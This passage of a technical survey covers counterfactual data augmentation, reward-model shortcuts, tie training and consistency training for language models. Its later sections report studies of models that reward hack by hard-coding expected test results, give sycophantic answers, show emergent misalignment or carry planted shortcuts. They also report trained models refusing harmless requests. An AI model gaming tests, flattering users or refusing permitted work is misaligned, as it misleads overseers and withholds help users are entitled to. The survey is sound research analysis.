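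Variety was not enough by itself either, because the retrieved words helped only when they were relevant to changing the label. On HANS, a test for models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment, accuracy was 68.2% with no edits, 64.4% with GPT-3's own edits and 72.6% with CORE's. When the researchers replaced CORE's trained search program with one that simply matched words, accuracy fell to 60.5%.

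About 40% of the CORE edits checked by hand had the wrong label. The method still worked, perhaps because the edits made up only 3% of the natural language inference data and 7% of the film reviews. Joshi and He's experiment with 7,000 examples is consistent with this explanation, since a large amount of ordinary data can limit the damage from flawed edits as well as from narrow ones.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, relaxed the rule against unnecessary changes. They adapted one language model to favourable film reviews and another to unfavourable ones. To reverse a review, they had the model with the opposite sentiment write a new sentence that had to mention the main things in the original, such as the plot or the source material. Earlier automatic methods had instead swapped or deleted single words.

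With RoBERTa as the classifier, these looser rewrites beat the automatic minimal edits on almost every test, but their results against human minimal edits were mixed. The version that kept the opening of each original scored 92.2% on Amazon reviews, compared with 92.0% for human edits and 90.4% for no edits. On tweets it scored 78.8%, compared with 81.3% for human edits and 77.9% for no edits. It also did well on a standard set of film-review sentences, but the language models that wrote the rewrites had been trained on that set, including its test portion.

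Howard and colleagues found that loosening the edits further did not help. Rewrites that stayed close to the originals did better than looser ones on tweets and Amazon reviews, and about the same on Yelp. Dropping the requirement to mention the same things as the original lowered accuracy on every test except the ordinary film reviews. They conclude that the best degree of similarity lies somewhere between a minimal edit and an unrelated text.

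The linear model of Joshi and He gives a reason to expect this. An edit that changes both the core and the spurious features fully to match the opposite class produces an ordinary example of that class. The spurious features still predict the label, so a model learns nothing from the augmented data that it could not learn from the originals. A model can also mistake core features for spurious ones if the edits leave them unchanged, and spurious features for core ones if the edits change them. Varying the edits avoids this trade-off better than making each one larger, because different minimal edits can cover different core features without changing the spurious ones.

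Looser rewriting also makes labels harder to guarantee. When Howard and colleagues checked 50 of the closer rewrites, only about half had changed sentiment. They therefore advise against using the rewrites as test data without checking the labels by hand.

### Newer language models as editors

GPT-2 and GPT-3, which wrote the edits in these two studies, are far weaker than current language models, but some newer models also struggle to flip labels. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) asked open models to make minimal edits and counted how often a BERT classifier changed its prediction. When editing the premise of a natural language inference pair, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters flipped the prediction on the first try in 40% of cases, and Qwen3 with 32 billion did so in 45%. Their method returns each failed edit to the model with feedback to try again. With written feedback, success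 rose to 57% and 60% on the premises, and to at least 98% on film reviews. They report that training on the edits substantially improved accuracy on original and human-edited test sets, with larger gains from better edits.

These rates depend on the classifier as well as the editor. A correct edit counts as a failure if BERT misclassifies it, and the process ends as soon as BERT's prediction changes, whether or not the meaning has changed. If BERT associates "not" with contradiction, inserting "not" may be the quickest way to change the prediction. A developer who trained on such edits without checking them could reinforce that shortcut.

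*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* avoids the negation problem by editing only the premise. It first finds the two-word phrases that best predict each label from the hypothesis alone, such as "nobody is", which always accompanied a contradiction in the original data. GPT-5-mini then edits the premise to flip the label, leaving the hypothesis and its phrase unchanged. GPT-5-mini judges its own edits alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the method keeps only those accepted unanimously. Each round of training uses one quarter edits, one quarter their originals, and one half a fresh random sample of ordinary examples.

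This training raised the share of pairs on which the classifier got both texts right from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 89.4% to 88.4%. But the test pairs came from the same editing procedure as the training pairs, which makes this test much like Joshi and He's tests on matching types of edit. It does not show how the classifier would handle changes to other core features or text from a new source.

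That study used ELECTRA-Small as its classifier because it takes little compute to train. BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, the main models in the other experiments, are also tiny by current standards. A current language model may already recognise core features that these classifiers had to learn from a few thousand examples, which would reduce both the benefit of label-flipping pairs and the harm from incomplete ones. The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa supports the guess about benefit but not the one about harm, since RoBERTa, the stronger model, was the one that lost accuracy on MNLI.

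A developer can check for some of these problems before training a model. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of unlabelled examples and propose surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. Each proposal comes with a short function that returns true or false for any text, so the developer can count exactly how often the pattern occurs with each label. The developer could run the same function on a dataset before and after editing to see whether the edits weakened the pattern's link to the label or strengthened it, as happened with negation in the human edits of natural language inference data.

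## Counterfactual pairs in reward models

The classifiers discussed so far label one text at a time, but a reward model learns from comparisons. Each training example has a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a person or an AI model preferred. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train a language model or to choose among its answers, so features that raise the score become more common in the output. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if 80% of preferred answers are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by choosing the longer answer. Other known shortcuts include bold type, bullet points, stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:", and agreement with the user.

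### How preference training works

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores, called the margin, determines how likely one answer is to win:

```
P(A beats B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ),  where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

loss on one comparison = −log σ(m),  where m = r(winner) − r(loser)
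```

A margin of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, and a margin of 2 means an 88% chance. Training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, most strongly when the model scored the loser higher.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, with the score

```
r(answer) = β · log( probability of the answer now / probability before training )
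```

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The same shortcuts can therefore enter a reward model and a language model trained with DPO.

### Two routes for a spurious attribute

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses how a spurious attribute gains influence under this loss. It treats an answer's score as a weighted sum of its features and assumes that margins stay small. Under these assumptions, the weights depend only on a few averages over the training comparisons.

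Take accuracy as the only core feature and length as the only spurious attribute. Let c and s be the average amounts by which the winner exceeds the loser in accuracy and in length. Let V_c and V_s be the average squares of those differences, and V_cs the average of their product. With unlimited data, their solution becomes

```
weight on accuracy = (2/β) · ( V_s·c − V_cs·s ) / ( V_c·V_s − V_cs² )
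weight on length   = (2/β) · ( V_c·s − V_cs·c ) / ( V_c·V_s − V_cs² )
```

Length can get a weight in two ways. If winners are longer on average, s is positive and length predicts the winner directly. If length differences are correlated with accuracy differences, V_cs is not zero, and some of the weight that belongs to accuracy is assigned to length. The table shows some cases with c = 0.5 and V_c = V_s = 1, leaving out the common factor 2/β.

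| s | V_cs | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

Accurate answers tend to be long, but in the second row winners are not longer than losers on average. Winners are therefore shorter than answers of similar accuracy usually are, and the model learns to penalise length.

Moya and colleagues prove that length gets some weight unless these averages happen to take special values. More data from the same source gives more precise estimates of the averages but does not change the averages themselves. A larger dataset therefore reduces only part of the error at deployment, and the part caused by the change in correlations remains. In a test with a small neural network, accuracy with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000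 comparisons.

The two routes cancel in the third row of the table, a special case of the theorem that is less unusual than it sounds. They cancel whenever accuracy alone decides the winner and the average length difference is proportional to the accuracy difference. More generally, if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and give length no weight, minimising the full loss on unlimited data recovers their preferences exactly, however strongly length and accuracy are correlated. With unlimited data, the model still learns a shortcut only if the attribute helps predict the winner beyond what the model can get from the core features.

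But that condition is easy to meet. Raters may like long answers, as in the fourth row, or the reward model may represent accuracy imperfectly, which makes length a useful substitute, as in Kaushik and colleagues' linear model. A developer who sees only that winners are usually longer can't tell whether the raters rewarded length or accuracy.

### Training on ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose label-preserving pairs adapted to comparisons. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious attributes, and choose the winner of each by coin toss. They leave the loss function unchanged.

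Because the winner is random, ties contribute nothing to the average differences c and s. Because the answers are equally accurate, they contribute nothing to V_c or V_cs either, but they do increase the average squared difference in length. Suppose a share α of the training data consists of ordinary comparisons, length and accuracy are uncorrelated, and T is the average squared length difference in the ties. Then

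```
weight on length with ties / weight without = α·V_s / ( α·V_s + (1 − α)·T )
```

If T is five times V_s, making 10% of the data ties cuts the weight on length to 64% of its former value, and making 30% ties cuts it to 32%. The weight on accuracy doesn't change, because ties dilute c and V_c equally. In the neural network test, when ties made up a quarter of the data and the training set was large enough, the network's accuracy on data with the correlation reversed rose from about 25% to about 70%.

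They also tested the method on a language model with one billion parameters, which had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. During training, irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age had a correlation of 0.99 with quality.

| Training data | Correlation holds | Correlation absent | Correlation reversed |
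|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The two sets of ties were the same size, so extra data cannot explain the ten-point gap between them when the correlation reversed. But if the three tests were equally hard, a model that ignored the irrelevant details should have scored about the same on all of them, so some reliance on those details probably remained.

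A developer who has identified a shortcut, such as favouring longer answers, can also add comparisons where the better answer is shorter. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the paper, notes that such comparisons have no natural stopping point, and too many would teach a model to penalise length. Training on a tie, by contrast, stops changing the model once it scores both answers equally. Ties can also reduce the weight the model gives to attributes nobody has identified, as long as some tied answers happen to differ in them.

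Readers of the post objected that the worst shortcut a reward model learns may be to reward answers for looking good to a fallible judge, and that the same judge would have to decide which pairs are ties. The reply was that careful judging can help correct for careless judging. If experts spend an hour on each pair and find the answers equally good, training on these ties reduces the weight the reward model gives to whatever impresses a hurried rater, but it cannot correct an error that the experts share.

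Ties may also be easy to obtain, because some developers already collect near-ties and discard them. The preference dataset used in *RRM* was filtered to remove comparisons in which the two answers had similar scores, on the grounds that their labels were more likely to be wrong. Wrong labels matter much less when labels are meant to be random.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, create pairs without rewriting anything. Their causal graph has two influences on a rater's preference: how well each answer serves the prompt, and artifacts such as length or formatting that have nothing to do with the prompt. To separate the two, they place existing answers under prompts from other examples and label the new comparisons by rule:

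- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original label stays.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, it wins.
- If neither does, the pair is a tie.

Suppose winning answers often contain bold type. After the shuffle, the same bold answers appear as losers under prompts they don't address, so bold type predicts the winner less well. The procedure yields 14 new comparisons for every original. Liu and colleagues took a random half of these and kept those where an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which increased the training set from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

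Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain came from difficult conversations (51.5% to 65.6%) and safety (78.5% to 83.9%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt, its choices averaged 1,770 characters, down from 2,992, and did better in a comparison with GPT-4 that corrects for length. The ties contributed little to this improvement. Without them, a language model trained on the reward model's judgements did slightly worse on one benchmark and slightly better overall on another.

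Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the augmented data removes the causal link from artifacts to preference. The labels do not guarantee this. Imagine a reward model that computes

```
score = relevance × (quality + length)
```

where relevance is 1 for an answer that belongs to the prompt and 0 for one that does not. It scores two off-topic answers equally, and it prefers an on-topic answer to an off-topic one. It therefore fits every new label perfectly while still rewarding length whenever both answers are on topic, which is the case that matters in use. The shorter answers in the experiment suggest that real reward models do not separate the two situations so neatly, and that what they learn from off-topic answers carries over to on-topic ones. But this is a fact about how the networks generalise, and the causal graph does not imply it.

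### Rewriting one quality at a time

*RRM* rearranges whole answers, so it gives no information about which of two relevant answers is better. Crome, a four-step method from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, also from Google DeepMind, adds edits that target particular qualities. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of spurious attributes and Crome as strengthening the influence of intended ones, although Crome also uses ties to weaken spurious attributes.

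1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, identifies five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. The same model rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse on one attribute, with as little other change as possible. An improved version beats its original, and the original beats a worsened version.
3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, are placed under an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
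4. A filter keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong, and a fresh reward model trains on these together with the original data.

The loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss for pairs with a winner and a second term for ties:

```
loss = − Σ log σ(m)                               (original and rewritten pairs)
       − (λ/2) · Σ [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ]       (ties)
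```

The second term is smallest when the two scores are equal, and the experiments set λ to 1. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in this term, which would reward unequal scores.) The original dataset has about 60,000 comparisons, and the final one is roughly 3.5 times as large, similar to the one for *RRM*.

The rewriter leaves traces in the text, a problem that Reber and colleagues correct by rewriting twice. Here, improved answers win and worsened answers lose, so the traces appear in both winners and losers. They do not predict the winner if the filter leaves equal numbers of improved and worsened answers.

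The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over three training runs, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. These reward models read both answers together and predict which is better.

| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
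| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome also did well on a benchmark that alters prompts and answers in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing them or adding spaces around punctuation. Although Crome had not been trained on such alterations, it scored 72.7%, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training.

Crome did worse than RRM in some other comparisons. With reward models that score each answer separately, Crome still had the highest average, at 85.5% against 83.5% for RRM, but it trailed RRM by 3.3 points on hard chat and 0.9 on ordinary chat. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, the pairwise version of Crome trailed RRM by 3.1 points on hard chat. On new comparisons from the same source as the training data, Crome scored 74.0%, slightly below both ordinary training (74.6%) and RRM (75.2%). A small loss of this kind is expected when a method removes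 a shortcut that still works on the original distribution.

Some of Crome's advantage may come from Gemini, since it adds new text that Gemini wrote, while RRM only rearranges existing answers. With the open model Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, Crome's average fell to 85.2%, which halved its lead over RRM. The method doesn't depend on one particular rewriter, but the quality of the edits matters.

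### When quality and length change together

A theorem in the Crome paper explains why edits to quality attributes might be enough, even if nobody can list the spurious ones. It assumes that every attribute is either present or absent and that the true reward depends only on a few quality attributes and pairs of them. It also assumes that each edit flips exactly one quality attribute, and that quality attributes do not cause spurious ones. An answer and its edited version then have the same length, formatting and style, so any part of the score that depends only on these cancels when one subtracts one score from the other. A regression that favours sparse solutions can recover the true reward with an error of roughly

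```
R · ( 1/k + √( log(k + ℓ) / n ) )
```

where k is the number of quality attributes, ℓ the number of spurious ones, n the number of edited pairs, and R the combined size of the coefficients outside the few largest. The number of spurious attributes matters little because it appears only inside the logarithm. With five quality attributes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 increases the second term by about 40%.

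The theorem assumes that changing a quality attribute leaves spurious attributes unchanged, which is rarely true of text. A more complete answer is usually longer, and a clearer one may have more headings. The same paper acknowledges that changing a quality attribute can also change spurious ones, and it adds ties for this reason, showing the same two answers under an unrelated question and labeling them equal. The theorem doesn't include these ties, so it cannot show that they correct the problem.

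The linear model of Moya and colleagues helps fill this gap. Suppose length and accuracy are uncorrelated in the original data, and winners are longer on average. Adding pairs that differ only in accuracy reduces s and V_s by the same factor, so the weight on length does not change. Even perfect quality edits would therefore strengthen the accuracy signal but leave the length shortcut in place, so ties are needed to remove it. Ties are also needed if the improved answers are longer, because the edits then strengthen the shortcut by adding comparisons in which the longer answer wins.

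The experiments support this, since every version of Crome with some kind of tie did better on average than the version with quality edits alone. Of the three kinds of tie tested, rewriting the losing answer to match the winner's quality while keeping its own style gave the best results on the benchmark of irrelevant alterations. Pairing answers with an unrelated question gave the best results on RewardBench. The third kind, simple paraphrases, can accidentally change an answer's quality, according to the paper.

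Crome also has the coverage problem described for incomplete edits. The rewritten pairs give no extra support to a quality that is missing from the list of five or that Gemini seldom changes. If two answers differ in that quality but are later labeled a tie, the reward model may even learn to ignore it.

### Whether two irrelevant answers are equally good

Both *RRM* and Crome assume that two answers to the wrong question are equally bad. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked house, and the training data contain one answer that gives detailed instructions and one that declines. If both are paired instead with the question "How long should I boil an egg?", neither is useful, but the instructions are still dangerous, and most developers would want them to score lower. Labelling the pair a tie trains the reward model to ignore this difference.

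Harm is the clearest exception, but there are others. An insult or a false accusation against a real person is bad under any prompt. Conversely, "Could you tell me more about what you need?" is a passable reply to almost anything. The edit changes the question, so the tie label is right only if everything that made one answer better depended on the old question.

A related but riskier rule in *RRM* ranks an answer written for the prompt above one written for another prompt, even if the first answer lost its original comparison. Under the burglary prompt, the instructions would therefore rank above a recipe for boiled eggs. Liu and colleagues assume that losing answers are still acceptable because a language model usually wrote them for that prompt. This assumption is least plausible for safety data, and their training data include 26,874 comparisons from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

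The filters make such mistakes more likely to stay in the training data. *RRM* treats 50% as the correct probability for a tie and keeps the pair only if an ordinary reward model's prediction differs from that by at least 20 percentage points. If the reward model rightly gives a harmless answer a 90% chance of beating a harmful one, the filter treats the prediction as a large error and keeps the mislabelled pair. It drops a pair of harmless answers that the model already scores equally.

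The measured effects on safety are nevertheless mostly good. Crome's safety score rose by almost ten points. RRM's rose in its own paper but fell by about three points in the Crome paper's pairwise comparison. Any loss of sensitivity to harm apparently did not extend to answers that address the prompt. But these benchmarks compare two answers to the same prompt, so they would not detect a reward model that had stopped penalising harmful material in irrelevant answers.

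The results were less encouraging on a test with harmful requests. When reward models chose the best of 32 answers, attacks succeeded on 39.4% of harmful prompts with Crome and 42.1% with ordinary training. Crome's rate was lower, at 32.2%, when it chose between only two answers, and the other reward models also produced more harmful output when they had more answers to choose from.

A developer could avoid the problem by excluding from the ties pairs in which either answer would be objectionable under any prompt. That requires judging each answer, which is the work that shuffling existing answers was supposed to save.

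### Choosing which ties to use

Most candidate ties do little. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculate how much each one contributes and train on the most useful. Let m be the margin that the trained model assigns to a tie, meaning its score for answer A minus its score for answer B. Half the time the label is "A wins", which pushes m up, and half the time it is "B wins", which pushes m down. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a label pushes harder the more it contradicts the model, so the two pushes balance only when m is zero:

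```
net downward push on m = ½·σ(m) − ½·σ(−m) = ½ · tanh(m/2)
```

| Margin m | Model's probability that A wins | Push up from "A wins" | Push down from "B wins" | tanh(m/2) | Net push down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.462 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.009 | 0.491 | 0.964 | 0.482 |

A pair labeled as a tie produces no gradient if the model already scores both responses equally. The gradient grows with the margin between the two scores but levels off at one half, so a margin of 4 has only about twice the effect of a margin of 1.

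Reducing a tie's margin does not always reduce overall reliance on spurious attributes. Suppose a model gives length a weight of 0.2 and emojis a weight of 0.1. In one tie, answer A is one unit longer than answer B and has one fewer emoji, so A's margin is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Training can shrink this margin by lowering the weight on length or by raising the weight on emojis.

Which weight moves more depends on the ordinary comparisons. If emojis have a 0.9 correlation with quality in those comparisons and length has none, the model can raise the emoji weight and lower the quality weight with little effect on its other predictions. The emoji weight then moves about five times as far as the length weight, rising from 0.10 to about 0.15 as the length weight falls from 0.20 to 0.19. The tie's margin shrinks to 0.04, but total reliance, measured as the sum of the squared weights, grows from 0.050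 to 0.059.

The influence of a tie is therefore the product of tanh(m/2), which measures how hard the tie pushes, and an alignment term, which measures whether the push reduces the model's existing spurious reliance after the other weights have adjusted. Moya and colleagues prove that, for small amounts of tie data, choosing the ties with the greatest influence is the best use of a fixed budget. Calculating the alignment term requires the curvature of the loss and some measure of spurious reliance, which are hard to obtain for a large model. They therefore also study a simpler rule that picks the ties with the largest margins, whichever answer scores higher. This is the best rule that uses only margins if the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as those in the ordinary comparisons.

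In a linear model where everything could be measured exactly, the formula correctly predicted whether a single tie would raise or lower reliance in 99.8% of cases. Every tie it predicted would raise reliance did so. Choosing 100 ties by margin worked as well as choosing about 300 at random.

The researchers then fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on two tasks and reversed the spurious correlation at test time. One task was a version of the hotel problem. The other used pairs of safe and unsafe answers in which, during training, the safe answer usually contained more emojis. With 500 ties, choosing by margin gave 92.1% accuracy on hotels, compared with 74.6% for choosing at random, and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 59.3%. This advantage shrank as the number of ties approached the whole pool, since both methods then select nearly the same ties. Choosing by margin also did as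 well as the full calculation on hotels and better on emojis, with less computation.

The ties in these tasks are nearly genuine by construction, because a program swaps the irrelevant hotel details or deletes the emojis. Natural data have no such guarantee, and a large margin can also mean that one answer really is better. If a pool contains mislabelled ties, such as the burglary instructions paired with a refusal, choosing by margin would tend to pick them early. Checking the ties is therefore more important when they are selected this way, especially with a small budget, where each mistake would have a larger effect.

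### Counterfactuals as a diagnostic

Some methods reduce shortcuts without creating training pairs. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* builds the invariance into the training objective. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual texts only to set the weight of each original comparison.

For each comparison, a set of rules produces versions of the winning answer with plainer formatting, fewer words or a more neutral tone. During training, the current reward model scores these versions against the unchanged losing answer. If m is the original margin and m′ the margin after an edit, then

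```
sensitivity = average of |m − m′|  +  μ · (share of edits after which the answer loses)
weight      = max( 0.1, 1 − sensitivity )
```

where μ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. If removing bold type lowers a margin from 2.0 to 1.6, the comparison counts for 60% of its normal weight. If the margin falls to 0.5, it counts for 10%, the minimum.

The researchers trained reward models based on the open models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on a public preference dataset. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge substance despite differences in style, overall accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.1% for the smaller model and from 72.2% to 74.2% for the larger one. The biggest gain was on the hardest comparisons, where the smaller model improved from 41.3% to 50.0%. Guessing would also score 50%, so the method removed a misleading preference there, but the model still couldn't reliably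 pick the better answer. Accuracy on easy comparisons barely changed. On a newer version of RewardBench, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one 0.1.

When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, lower than with no weights. A reward model that has not yet learned its shortcuts cannot be used to identify the comparisons that encourage them. Accuracy improved steadily as the researchers updated the weights more often.

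Using counterfactuals this way makes the method less vulnerable to bad edits. If an edit accidentally removes a useful fact, a good comparison loses some weight, but no false label enters the data. However, the correction is weaker. A comparison in which the winner is both better and better formatted may lose most of its weight, and the reward model then learns less about quality from it. The method also examines only winning answers, so it misses cases where a losing answer's style sways the score. Like other forms of reweighting, it cannot supply comparisons that the data lack, such as those in which the answer that agrees with the user loses.

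## Training a language model to answer paired prompts alike

Developers can also train a language model directly on counterfactual pairs, without a reward model. Consistency training does this with label-preserving pairs. A developer adds a cue, such as a user's guess, to the original prompt (the "clean" prompt) to make a "wrapped" prompt. The model's own answer to the clean prompt serves as the label, so nobody has to write or grade one.

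### Matching outputs

Bias-augmented consistency training, the method of Chua and colleagues, works on the model's written answers.

1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5".
2. Sample an answer from the model, with its reasoning.
3. Add a cue to the prompt, such as "A maths expert usually answers B".
4. Fine-tune the model to give the answer from step 2 to the wrapped prompt.

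The loss for each pair is

```
loss = − log P( clean answer | wrapped prompt )
```

Chua and colleagues applied this method to GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 10,000 examples in which a user suggests an answer. They varied the suggestion's wording and position, and mixed in 10,000 ordinary instructions so that the model would not learn to ignore instructions in general. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. On tasks absent from training, this gap fell from 23 percentage points to 3. A control model trained on clean prompts with clean answers still had a gap of 16 points, so most of the improvement came from the pairing.

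### Matching activations

Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead made the comparison inside the model. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer updates a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These lists, called residual stream activations, carry information from layer to layer.

The researchers first tried copying activations from a clean prompt over those from the wrapped prompt. A model with 2 billion parameters resisted a wrong suggestion on 49% of questions without copying, 86% with copying at every layer and position, and 65% with copying at a single layer.

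Copying is impractical in normal use, because a real user's prompt does not come with a clean version. Activation consistency training instead teaches the model to produce the clean activations itself:

```
loss = average over layers and shared tokens of
       ‖ h_now(wrapped prompt) − h_start(clean prompt) ‖²
```

Here h_start comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The average covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model's behaviour diverge. This shared ending includes the whole question if the cue comes before it, but leaves few tokens to compare if the cue comes last.

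Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. They trained separate models to resist a user's wrong suggestion and to refuse harmful requests disguised by the text around them. The table also includes two alternatives, fine-tuning on answers from older models and DPO with the clean answer preferred over the wrapped answer. The last two columns each give results on two test sets. The harmless requests in the final column only look harmful.

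| Training | Resists wrong suggestion | Accuracy without suggestion | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% / 47.2% | 89.5% / 98.1% |
| Older models' answers | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% / 13.9% | 82.6% / 87.5% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% / 8.1% | 83.7% / 63.8% |
| Activation matching | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% / 24.0% | 81.4% / 95.2% |
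| Output matching | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% / 8.4% | 77.9% / 73.1% |

Gemini already resisted most wrong suggestions, so it had little room to improve. Its gain from activation matching was within the margin of error. On the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, both methods raised resistance from 68% to about 80%. The older answers in the sycophancy test came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered Gemini's accuracy by 24 points, which is a good reason to use the current model's own answers.

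Output matching was far more effective than activation matching against harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless ones. The choice of training pairs may explain the extra refusals. Irpan and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one, so every wrapped prompt had a refusal as its target. Wrapping therefore predicted refusal, and a model could fit the data by refusing anything with an elaborate framing. If the data also included wrapped harmless requests with helpful answers, wrapping would no longer reliably predict refusal. The researchers expect that mixing in suitable data would reduce the unnecessary refusals, but they did not test this.

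A similar correlation affects their sycophancy pairs, in which the user's preferred option is always wrong rather than chosen at random. If a model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly and spreads its errors evenly, its clean answer matches a wrong suggestion about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for a random suggestion. The model can therefore learn to avoid whichever option the user suggests. The test also used only wrong suggestions, so a model that had learned to contradict users would have scored well.

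### Two causal assumptions

Consistency training assumes that the cue is irrelevant to the correct answer and that the model's answer to the clean prompt is correct, but either assumption can fail.

In one training pair from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, the clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user will take significant risks for potentially higher returns. The researchers treat the added sentence as a trigger for reckless advice, but a competent financial adviser would consider a client's risk tolerance. The adviser might still recommend keeping the emergency fund safe, but explain the choice differently or suggest using other money for risky investments. A model that learned to give identical answers would ignore the user's preference.

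Chua and colleagues also found that training lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistake, such as copying an incorrect sentence exactly. The user's mistake is irrelevant to a factual question, but it is part of the correct output when the task is to copy it.

Suppose the model answers the clean Jupiter question by saying that Saturn has more mass, and the user in the wrapped prompt suggests Jupiter. The training target is still Saturn, so the model learns to keep its wrong answer when the user suggests the right one. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 62.9% of Chua and colleagues' clean test questions correctly. At that accuracy, with four options and random suggestions, the user would be right and the target wrong in about 9% of training examples.

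Chua and colleagues accept such errors because they want people to be able to predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, which requires consistency rather than correctness. That defence is reasonable for mistakes about planets but not for harmful behaviour. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe, so they trained only on prompts that the model originally handled safely.

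### Models that misbehave from the start

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested the effect on models that already behaved badly. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, produced 108 such models by fine-tuning open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each had one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the results that a test expects.
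- *Emergent misalignment* is the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad advice.
- *Sycophancy* here means confirming a user's wrong solution to an arithmetic problem.
- *A planted shortcut* links the mention of a restaurant's ambiance to a positive rating, as described earlier.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two were output matching and activation matching. In the other five, a model generates answers, then selects, scores or revises them, and trains on the result. For example, one method keeps the most confident of three answers, and another keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in a different format. The table shows the share of training runs in which the fault became less common and, for the two matching methods, the average change in percentage points.

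| Fault | All methods | Activation matching | Output matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Planted shortcut | 50% | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Consistency training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. For output matching alone, chance could explain the increase in sycophancy, since there were only 20 runs. The paper attributes the contrast with Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Its sycophantic models often misbehaved even on clean prompts, so training them to respond the same way to wrapped prompts reproduced the misbehavior there. The sample pair leaves some doubt about this explanation, because its clean prompt only asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no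 opinion to endorse.

The paper also proposes that consistency training reinforces stable behaviours and weakens erratic ones. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. When models of two sizes answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. These results fit the proposal, but they cover only two behaviours.

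Part of the benefit may be unrelated to consistency. In a control experiment, models were trained on one of their own answers to each prompt, with no selection or pairing. Reward hacking fell in 70% of these runs, by 7.1 points on average, and sycophancy barely changed. Output and activation matching reduced reward hacking much more, which suggests that the pairs contribute to that reduction.

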